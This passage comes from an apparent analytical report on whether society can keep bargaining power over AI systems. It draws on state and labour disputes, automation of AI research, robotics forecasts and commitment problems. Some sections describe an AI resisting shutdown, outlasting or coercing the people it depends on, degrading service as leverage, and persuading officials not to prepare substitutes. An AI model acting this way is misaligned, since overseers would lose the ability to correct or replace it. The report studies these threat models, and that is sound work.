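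The model also assumes that the robot and the human ultimately want the same thing, so it cannot describe a conflict of interest. Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty would help when the designers have misdescribed what the AI should be uncertain about. They imagine an AI that is built to maximise people's internal satisfaction but does not know what produces it. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist being turned off to stop it from drugging people.

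### Threatening the operator instead

If present systems are not agents, the party to deter is the operator. A company minds losing revenue without being designed to. Engineers could then try to make the AI indifferent to shutdown while customers and governments threatened the company with a cut-off. But the company would have its own reasons to resist, and backup generators or a second cloud provider would help it. Carrying out the threat would also still hurt everyone who used the service.

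This division of labour works only for behaviour that the operator can control. OpenAI already had strong reasons to prevent its agents from attacking Hugging Face. A threat of punishment could hardly have alerted the company to the attack, though it might have given OpenAI more reason to act on the earlier alarms. When an AI does things that its operator neither wants nor notices, deterring the operator restrains the AI only to the extent that the operator supervises it.

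## How has mutual dependence worked between states and in labour disputes?

No society has yet bargained with an AI it could not do without, but states and workers have long bargained by withholding things that others need. Some of these disputes show how long each side could hold out. They are a biased sample, because a party whose threat succeeds may never have to carry it out. The disputes with the best data are therefore mostly those in which the threat did not work immediately.

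### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of mutual dependence between states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). When two countries trade, both gain, so either can hurt the other by stopping. The country that could better bear the interruption has power over the other, even if trade never stops. Hirschman called this the influence effect. The economist Barry Eichengreen explains that it allows a dominant state to arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but less than 2 per cent of Germany's was with Bulgaria.

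Hirschman thought that a country's dependence grew with how much it gained from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and how strong the domestic interests behind it were. Bulgarian farmers who sold their crops to Germany had reason to want their government to stay on good terms with Berlin. An indispensable AI service could gain defenders in the same way, since companies that had built their business on it would lobby against a cut-off.

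Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that interdependence gives power to the less dependent side, and they distinguished two kinds of dependence. A country is sensitive to a disruption if it suffers before it has had time to change its policies, and vulnerable if it would still suffer after changing them. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise. But if only one can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

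These accounts mostly concern pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at whole networks, in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect), provided it has laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman conclude that the United States and its allies could both watch and block international bank messages, while on the internet the United States could watch but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

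Keohane and Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs developed, whereas Farrell and Newman expect them to last. The disagreement matters for AI because a few cloud companies and chipmakers are similar hubs. A government with authority over them might be able to stop an operator that thousands of separate customers could not.

### Russian gas and Europe

Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, according to the European Commission. In the second half of that year Gazprom, the Russian state-controlled exporter, sent less gas than buyers expected and let the storage sites it controlled in Europe run low. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and in April Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria. It then reduced deliveries through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, and stopped them around the end of August.

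Gas on the main European market cost less than €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021, but the price briefly passed €300 in August 2022. According to Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, EU governments set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and companies from energy costs.

Europe replaced the gas faster than many expected. Germany opened its first floating terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) in December 2022, ten months after the invasion. Between August 2022 and March 2023, EU countries used about 18 per cent less gas than their recent average. Russia's share of their gas imports fell to 19 per cent in 2024 and an estimated 13 per cent in 2025. By late 2025, the market price was below €30 again.

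In Keohane and Nye's terms, Europe was extremely sensitive but less vulnerable than it looked. In March 2022 the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that a sudden stop to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's output by 0.5 to 3 per cent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such calculations irresponsible, and industry leaders predicted disaster. The German economy stagnated in 2023 but did not collapse. But this was an easier test than a sudden stop, because deliveries fell over several months and the winter was mild. Europe also outbid poorer countries for LNG, and Pakistan, for example, struggled to buy enough for its power stations.

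The cut-off did not make European governments abandon Ukraine. It probably cost Russia little at first, because high prices made up for the lost sales. In 2023, with prices lower and most of its European customers gone, Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years. It could not simply sell the gas to China, because no pipeline connected China to the fields that had supplied Europe. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end imports of Russian LNG by the start of 2027 and of pipeline gas by that autumn.

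Russia may have had more influence when it was not threatening to cut off gas. Germany went on supporting a second Nord Stream pipeline for years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, partly because German industry wanted cheap gas. Hirschman would have predicted this, though it is hard to tell how much fear of losing supplies shaped German policy. Europe has also come to depend on the United States, which supplied more than half of the EU's LNG in 2025 and so gained part of the power that Russia lost.

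### American chips and Chinese rare earths

The United States and China can each withhold something the other needs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

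In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Many observers took this as retaliation for tighter chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

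The American government then made some concessions. By July it had lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and said it would let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker AI chip, to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the H20 decision to the agreement on magnets. This is some of the best evidence that countervailing power can restrain a much richer opponent, although Nvidia had also been lobbying for the sales.

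China announced much wider controls in October 2025. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, products made abroad with Chinese materials. The United States had long used the same method against foreign products containing American chip technology, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month and agreed to a one-year truce. Under it, China suspended the October controls but kept the licensing rules it had introduced in April.

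The truce was only just holding in early December 2026. On 9 November, a day before the suspension was due to lapse, China extended it to 10 January 2027. A week later the United States issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, suppliers now need a licence to send chips to overseas data centres that they know will provide computing services to these companies. Existing data centres have 90 days to get approval.

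China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. Letting the suspension lapse would have allowed China to retaliate without announcing anything new, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The next day Washington proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that the rate could double, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026).

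Pettit's 1996 argument fits part of this. Neither government can use its strongest controls with impunity, and neither has used them since Busan. But fear of retaliation may not be the only reason. The Straits Times also mentions Xi's wish for calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. The truce has not prevented smaller moves. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June China added ten American companies to its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement.

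The people who depend on these supplies have little security. A factory that needs dysprosium, one of the seven metals under the April licences, still needs an official to approve each shipment, and a company that needs one of the five other metals can count on the suspension only until January. Schmidt would call this mutual domination between the two states. Car workers in Chicago and engineers in Shenzhen are exposed to the decisions of both governments and have no control over them.

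The United States and China are each trying to depend less on the other. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. Before the new US rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that this could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The institute expected smuggled chips to supply another 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

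The American government bought a stake in the rare-earth producer MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price, but the company did not expect its large new magnet factory to start until 2028. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that American defence companies may no longer use Chinese magnets from January 2027. It puts China's magnet exports from January to August 2026 at a record 41,892 tonnes, of which only 9.6 per cent went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. The low share could mean that American buyers are finding other suppliers, or that they can't get the licences they need.

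### Two strikes against the American government

Striking workers withhold their labour but intend to keep their jobs. Although federal law forbade it, postal workers and air traffic controllers both went on strike, eleven years apart and with opposite results.

The postal strike began in New York on 18 March 1970. About 200,000 workers joined within days, and the mail stopped in many large cities. President Nixon sent more than 20,000 troops to New York to move it. They achieved little, partly because postal clerks had spent years memorising which addresses belonged to which delivery routes. The strike lasted eight days. Postal workers received a 6 per cent pay rise and then another 8 per cent as part of a reorganisation of the postal service, and the government dismissed nobody.

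The air traffic controllers looked even harder to replace, because each needed years of training. Their union, PATCO, wanted higher pay, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. About 13,000 controllers walked out on 3 August 1981. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and dismissed the 11,345 who did not.

Air travel continued because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had prepared. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had refused to strike kept about half of scheduled flights running at first, and well over two-thirds within weeks. The FAA limited traffic at the 22 busiest airports, in some cases until at least 1983. It had promised to rebuild the workforce in about two years, but staffing didn't return to normal for closer to ten.

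Airlines said they were losing tens of millions of dollars a day in the first weeks. Later estimates of the total cost run into billions, depending on what they include. Reagan had put the cost of the union's demands at $681 million, so the government may well have paid more to defeat the strike than it would have paid to settle it. It presumably thought that giving in would encourage other federal unions to strike.

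PATCO had shown that air traffic controllers were very hard to replace, but the government didn't need to replace them all. It only had to keep enough flights running for the public to tolerate the disruption. Similarly, an AI could be irreplaceable at its usual level of service and still have little bargaining power if people could get by on half that service. Half might be far too little for ambulances and blood deliveries.

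Employers can withhold work too, by locking their employees out. In 2002 shipping companies and terminal operators closed 29 ports on the American west coast for ten days during a dispute with about 10,500 dockworkers, whom they accused of deliberately working slowly. Imports piled up offshore, and the ports reopened only after President Bush obtained a court order. The dockworkers' slowdown, if there was one, resembles an AI degrading its service. The lockout resembles the hospital's off-switch, because the employers' only response to slow service was to stop it entirely.

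### The republican case for strikes

In *Quitting Work but Not the Job* (2016), the political theorist Alex Gourevitch defends strikes as a remedy for domination. Strikers refuse to work but claim that the job is still theirs, which seems to contradict the idea of a contract that either side may end. Gourevitch answers that most workers have no property to live on. They can leave a particular employer, but they have to work for someone, and any employer will have wide powers to give them orders. A strike lets them resist those powers without giving up their livelihood.

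In *The Right to Strike* (2018), Gourevitch describes the strike as a right to resist oppression. Because the law protects the property and contracts that make workers dependent, he thinks they need not wait for it to free them. Unlike Pettit, who prefers constitutional provision, Gourevitch values the strike because dominated people can use it themselves.

Gourevitch also recognises that a purely legal strike is of little use to workers who are easy to replace, such as cleaners, because they will lose if they stand aside while others take their jobs. He therefore defends mass pickets and sit-down strikes that keep replacements out, even where these are illegal.

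One objection is that strikes can limit other people's freedom. Someone who wants the cleaner's job may be poorer than the cleaner. And a union that could ground a country's aircraft at will and with impunity would dominate passengers on Pettit's definition, even if its members' employer treated them badly. Gourevitch can reply that strikers lose their wages and risk their jobs, so they don't act with impunity, and that oppression justifies some interference with others. But somebody has to decide who is oppressed, and the strikers would be judging their own case. Workers' power to strike also depends on where they work, not only on how badly employers treat them. If an AI service dominated millions of patients, a few hundred technicians at a large data centre might be able to stop it, but the patients could not.

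### When withholding works

The postal workers won because nobody else could do their jobs quickly enough, whereas the controllers lost because a worse substitute was tolerable. Both Germany and PATCO misjudged how hard something would be to replace. The numerical bargaining examples assumed that each side knew how much a breakdown would hurt the other, but in practice people may find out only when it happens. An AI's customers could learn more about how much they need it by running without it for a day than by asking its supplier.

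Stockpiles give people time to find a substitute. European governments required gas storage sites to be at least 80 per cent full by November 2022, and the sites reached about 95 per cent. The stored gas could not have replaced Russian supplies for long, but it got Europe through the winter while companies built import terminals. Chinese companies likewise bought large quantities of high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024. People cannot store the answers they will need from an AI next week, but a hospital can store blood, printed schedules and an older model ready to run.

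Each side in a dispute is stronger when its members and allies act together. When US air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, airline pilots kept flying and other unions gave the strikers little practical help. Russia could cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria first because each country had its own contracts, but both got gas from their neighbours, and EU countries later agreed to save gas together. American control of chip supplies depends on cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan.

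Each use of a threat also encourages its target to become less dependent. Russia lost most of its largest gas market within two years. When China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan invested in the Australian producer Lynas, but American dependence on China remained high fifteen years later. Targets do not always act on the incentive, especially where the substitute costs more and the danger seems to have passed. Using human control over an AI's inputs as a threat would probably have the same effect, since an operator that had once lost its electricity would have good reason to build its own power station.

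### Where the comparison with AI fails

An operator with enough chips can copy a trained AI model in far less time than it takes to train a controller, whereas a union cannot copy its members and Gazprom cannot sell the same gas twice. This helps people who have a second model ready, because they could quickly run more copies of it to replace the first. But it also means that shutting down one copy may barely affect an AI while its other copies keep running. Thousands of copies might also act alike without having to organise. Strikes often fail because some workers need the money or disagree with their leaders, and copies of one model might have no such differences.

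These disputes also moved slowly enough for people to respond. The controllers had 48 hours to decide, Europe had months to prepare for the worst of the cut-off, and officials in Washington and Beijing have spent more than a year negotiating over licences. An AI could stop thousands of services in the same second, and it might make different offers to thousands of customers at once, before they had compared them. In a 1978 essay Hirschman argued that weaker countries have one advantage he had missed in 1945, because they watch the relationship closely while the stronger country is occupied with other things. Customers would not have that advantage over an AI that could attend to all of them at once.

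The largest difference is that people may be able to change what an AI wants. Reagan could dismiss the controllers but could not make them prefer longer hours, whereas the hospital's engineers might be able to retrain their AI instead of bargaining with it. An AI could also influence the people who depend on it. Germany gained friends in Bulgaria by buying from its farmers, and an AI that advised officials every day might persuade them that they did not need to prepare a substitute for it.

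## Does growing capability weaken the human side of the balance?

AI systems may come to need people less, and people may come to need AI more. Either change would favour the AI or its operator, and either could happen without the other. A hospital could become unable to operate without an AI that still needs technicians every day. An AI company could automate most of its research while its customers could still manage without the company.

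Automation of the human-held inputs has gone furthest in AI research, which retraining depends on. It has gone much less far in the factories, power stations and repair crews that keep the chips running.

### AI research

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

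Much of the supervision is automatic too. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at a time in August. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human. People remain in charge, but they depend on software to pick out the transcripts they need to see.

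METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. METR's report, published on 5 November, estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which mostly assisted researchers and did little work entirely on its own.

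These estimates could be too high. They rely on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Staff who used the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, although the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. People may misjudge how much AI helps them, and a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead bases his estimate on the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output,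 if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Experiments with open-source programmers give weaker results. In early 2025, using AI made their tasks take 19 per cent longer. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for programmers returning from the first study and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both later estimates are also consistent with no effect. But METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger for the people and tasks that dropped out of the experiment. The study also used earlier models, and its participants' work differs from Anthropic's.

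Automating research weakens researchers' position first. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless its board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. The board could hardly have run the company without them. A company that needed only a few researchers could more easily ignore such a threat, even if the staff made it because they thought a system was dangerous.

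The company's managers could still order the AI to be retrained. But if AI systems designed the training and checked the results, the managers would know less about what the retraining had changed. Anthropic acknowledges that AI-led development could make its systems harder for people to understand or control.

### Chips, electricity and repairs

AI has also begun to help design chips and run data centres. Google announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified a circuit for a forthcoming AI chip. AlphaEvolve had also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Since 2018, Google has let AI control the cooling in some data centres, though human operators can take over.

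These systems save money and engineers' time but leave most human leverage over hardware in place. That leverage lies mainly with the few companies that can make advanced chips, and a better design still has to go through their factories.

People disagree about how hard it would be to run those factories without human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of that knowledge has never been written down.

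Cotra replies that AI companies have a strong reason to train systems on this knowledge, because they want more chips than TSMC can make. A sufficiently capable AI might also work out the missing details by trial and error. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that routine tasks in existing factories are already automated and that the remaining workers deal with unusual faults.

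Data centre repairs pose a similar problem. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described robots that could clean and reconnect network cables, a common and fairly uniform job. Technicians also have to deal with leaking pipes, damaged connectors and previous technicians' mistakes. The electricity supply also depends on such repairs, since software can balance a grid but can't replace a transformer.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that robots are limited mostly by poor control rather than poor hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine can do skilled work when something competent directs it. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in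 six weeks.

The calculation assumes that the robot lasts that long. Lee worries about a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. In a week it would save about $5,000 in wages, so it would lose money if each repair cost more. And if people did the repairs, the owner would depend on them instead of the workers the robot had replaced.

### What self-sufficient AI would require

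In January 2026, Cotra proposed a demanding test of self-sufficiency, which a population of AI systems would pass if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Once AI systems could pass this test, people would have no leverage from withholding labour, though they might still be able to destroy things.

To stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power stations and data centres. To keep growing, they would eventually need more hardware, which would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits on the wafers and building new data centres and power stations. They would also need machines to make and repair the robots, and mines and factories to supply those machines. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic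 storms.

An AI that knew how to do all this might not be self-sufficient. If people had kept building and repairing the power stations themselves, the AI might not have enough robots in place when it needed them. Cotra doesn't expect this gap to last long, because AI companies and chipmakers would save money by automating as soon as they could. She thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

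Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent. Six years ago he reported on small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. Waymo's cars handled 99 per cent of situations long before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a driver. Building enough of them to replace most taxis will take years more. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects that making hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

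Cotra and Lee agree on what would change their minds. Lee would make his estimate earlier if humanoid robots quickly became cheaper, more numerous and easier to repair. Cotra would make hers later if general-purpose robotics stagnated or if automation stopped spreading through the industries that produce AI. She also thinks that very intelligent AI might do without robots altogether, perhaps by using tiny machines based on biology. Lee is more doubtful that it could do so quickly.

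Another reason to expect delay is that some skills can only be learned by acting in the world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's argument that systems such as self-driving cars have to meet real failures before they can learn from them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. Data centre owners would also object to a repair robot that learned by damaging working data centres.

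### How fast machines could build machines

Binder asks what would happen after AI could do people's work at a competitive cost. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machinery needed to make aluminium. From the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, he calculates that an economy that could also manufacture its workers could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

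As an illustration, suppose 100 machines can build another 100 in a year, after replacing any that wear out. If they do nothing else, there will be 200 after one year and 400 after two. If half their output goes to people instead, there will be 150 after one year and 225 after two. This fits Binder's estimate that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought similarly estimate that, with present physical technology and full automation of cognitive work, robots and the factories that make them could reproduce themselves about once a year. Before that, they expect a stage in which people follow instructions from AI, which might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. People would still do physical work at that stage, so they could refuse to do it.

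Even with a doubling time of one year, machines might not be able to replace people within a year of AI becoming capable enough. Binder expects the economy's production to take several years to double at first, because there would be few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. A society that noticed what was happening would have some time to respond, although investors would be eager to build the robots and their government might fear falling behind another country.

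Both estimates also take for granted much of what Lee doubts. The tables list a chip factory's purchases but leave out its technicians' knowledge. In Binder's model, robots are such a small part of the economy that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly slow growth. That partly answers Lee's worry about expensive repairs, but it doesn't help if there are some repairs that robots can't do at any price.

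### The people who do the remaining work

Every major industry today would stop producing if all the people left. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce something without people, however badly. At "parity", losing the AI would slow an industry more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the industry would produce more without human involvement, just as chess engines already play better without human help.

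Parity is close to what Emerson meant by balanced dependence, but it measures lost output, not how much either side wants that output. People would still have considerable power at parity, because losing them would do a lot of damage. The threat to stop work would have no force only at supremacy. Cotra expects AI research to become adequate in the next couple of years and reach parity a couple of years after that. She thinks research today would probably get stuck within weeks without people.

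Automating most tasks can leave the remaining workers with as much power as before. Suppose an AI service needs 20 kinds of work to run, and machines take over 19. If everyone who does the twentieth refuses, the service still stops. Each of these workers may even matter more than before, because a larger service now depends on them. In a mild version of this at Anthropic, Claude produces code so quickly that human reviewers have become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

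Binder uses almost the same example to show why a few unautomated tasks would not stop growth. If 19 of 20 tasks were automated, the people who had done them could all move to the twentieth, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Strikes would also be harder to win, because the employer would have far more replacements than it took to defeat the air traffic controllers in 1981.

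The remaining workers' power therefore depends on how hard they are to replace, and AI could make replacing them easier too. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. These workers would need very little training, so the AI could quickly replace anyone who refused. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

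The number of workers AI depends on also matters. Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee thinks it would be hard to reduce that number to a few thousand, because the work is spread all over the world and includes tasks such as handling unexpected machinery problems at a mine in Chile or crawling under a building to connect a cable. Such a large and scattered group would find it very difficult to organise a strike, but it would also be difficult to bribe or threaten. A few hundred specialists could agree on a strike quickly, but Cotra worries that an AI might then need to coerce or win over only those few hundred people.

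An AI could win a dispute without being self-sufficient, however, if it could hold out longer than people could. A system with spare parts for a year, its own gas supply and a few loyal technicians could not mine quartz or build chips, but it might easily outlast a hospital that needed it back by the weekend. So even if Lee is right that full self-sufficiency is 50 years away, the human side could become weak much sooner if society came to depend heavily enough on AI.

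### How much people need AI

In July 2026, 22 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in any part of their business. We can infer little from this about how many would be in trouble without it. A shop that uses AI to draft its advertisements can go back to writing them itself. A firm that relies on AI for something important may be able to switch to a rival model, although the rival could depend on the same cloud company.

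Better models don't necessarily make people more dependent on AI right away. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a test of realistic work tasks from many occupations, yet Epoch AI describes AI's economic effects as still muted. An AI can be very good at a task even if no business has reorganized around it.

A low rate of use can also hide a dangerous dependence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but airlines and hospitals depended on them and had to cancel thousands of flights and postpone operations. Similarly, an AI service used by 2 per cent of firms could be indispensable if those firms included the ones that run the electricity grid.

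Whether a service is indispensable depends on how quickly its users could restore an acceptable level of work without it. Recovering may get harder over time, even if the AI stays the same. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes could explain some of the difference. But if the doctors had lost some of their skill, the hospital would have a worse fallback than its managers thought, even with the same staff.

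Something similar could happen at the AI companies. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. If it became unavailable, the programmers would have to maintain a lot of software that none of them had written. They could presumably still do it, but more slowly, and newer programmers might never have worked without Claude.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a wider form of dependence. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can vote and complain, and institutions also have a practical reason to listen, because they work badly when too many people refuse to participate.

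Suppose AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. As wages fall, the government gets more of its money from companies that run AI, which gives it a reason to put their interests first. Those companies can use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people with almost no influence, without any AI seeking power or suddenly getting much more capable.

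In republican terms, the danger is that people would lose their reciprocal power over governments and companies. That power comes from being able to stop working and paying taxes, though people might never have thought of it as power because they rarely have to threaten to stop. A society could therefore control the electricity supply of every AI and still lose an important check on its own government.

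Binder makes a similar argument using oil states as an example. A ruler who gets his money from oil instead of taxpayers can ignore his people. Binder fears that full automation could put every government in that position.

The evidence from oil is less clear than this suggests. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for them to become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did become an obstacle to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil production from foreign companies and kept more of the profits. If they are right, it matters a good deal who receives the income from AI. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained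 one.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the paper more directly when it appeared. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could make each AI do what its users intended at little extra cost. He thought people who still owned property and could vote might use AI advisers to foresee the danger and defend their interests. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people would voluntarily hand over more and more power even if each system was aligned with its user.

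Greenblatt's objection is strongest where people can still act on the advice. A loyal AI could tell a worker that her union was losing its power, but it couldn't make her employer need her again. Citizens of a democracy would be in a better position, because a government that no longer needed their taxes might still need their votes. But whether it kept holding fair elections could depend on what would happen if it stopped.

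In the past, whether a government survived mass protests often depended on soldiers. On 31 January 2011, the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against the crowds demanding President Mubarak's resignation, and he resigned eleven days later. Even governments with plenty of oil money have needed people willing to carry out their orders. Binder expects automated armies to need fewer and fewer such people.

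## Can the balance last while power shifts?

So far, this report has described bargains between society and an AI as if each side's strength stays the same. If the AI comes to need people less, nobody may be able to hold it next year to the terms it accepts today. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep the terms. They developed the idea to explain wars, but it applies wherever no authority can enforce a promise.

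### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want it

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be some division that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that the other side doesn't, and may gain by misrepresenting them. A separate reason, the commitment problem, can arise even when the two sides know everything about each other.

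Suppose state A is growing stronger and state B is not. A would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, because the promise might prevent an attack now. But B can foresee that A will gain more by pressing its advantage once it is stronger. If B expects to decline far enough, and war would not be too damaging, it does better to fight while its chances are good. According to Fearon, B fears the peace it would have to accept later, so it may fight even if it doesn't expect A to attack.

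Fearon's example is the First World War. German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but no one could have held it to that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear probably made them more willing to risk a war that had other causes.

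### Ten years with an AI that is outgrowing people

Suppose again that cooperation between society and the AI is worth 100 a year. In the one-year bargain, society got 50 when each side would lose 60 from a stoppage, and 20 when the AI would lose nothing. Suppose also that the AI depends on people this year but will be self-sufficient from next year on. If society keeps the AI, society gets 50 this year and 20 in each of the next nine years, for a total of 230.

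Suppose also that this is the last year society can replace the AI, and that the replacement is a less capable system under human control. Society loses 60 this year because service stops during the changeover. The new system is then worth 40 a year, so society ends up with 300. Society does better to replace the AI now, even though it gives up a more valuable service.

Both sides would gain from a different bargain. If the AI gave society 30 a year from next year on, society would get 320 over the ten years and the AI 680. If society replaces the AI instead, the AI loses 60 this year and gets nothing afterwards. For waiting to be as good for society as replacement, the AI would have to give it about 27.8 a year ((300 − 50) ÷ 9). The AI would gladly promise that today, but next year society could no longer replace it, and the AI would gain by giving only 20. Society can work this out in advance,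 so it has no reason to believe the promise.

The AI can't solve the problem by giving society more now, either, because even if it gave society the whole 100 this year, society would get only 280 in total.

| What happens | Society this year | Society in each of the next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society keeps the AI | 50 | 20 | 230 |
| The AI gives up its whole share this year | 100 | 20 | 280 |
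| Society replaces the AI | −60 | 40 | 300 |
| The AI promises 30 a year and keeps its word | 50 | 30 | 320 |

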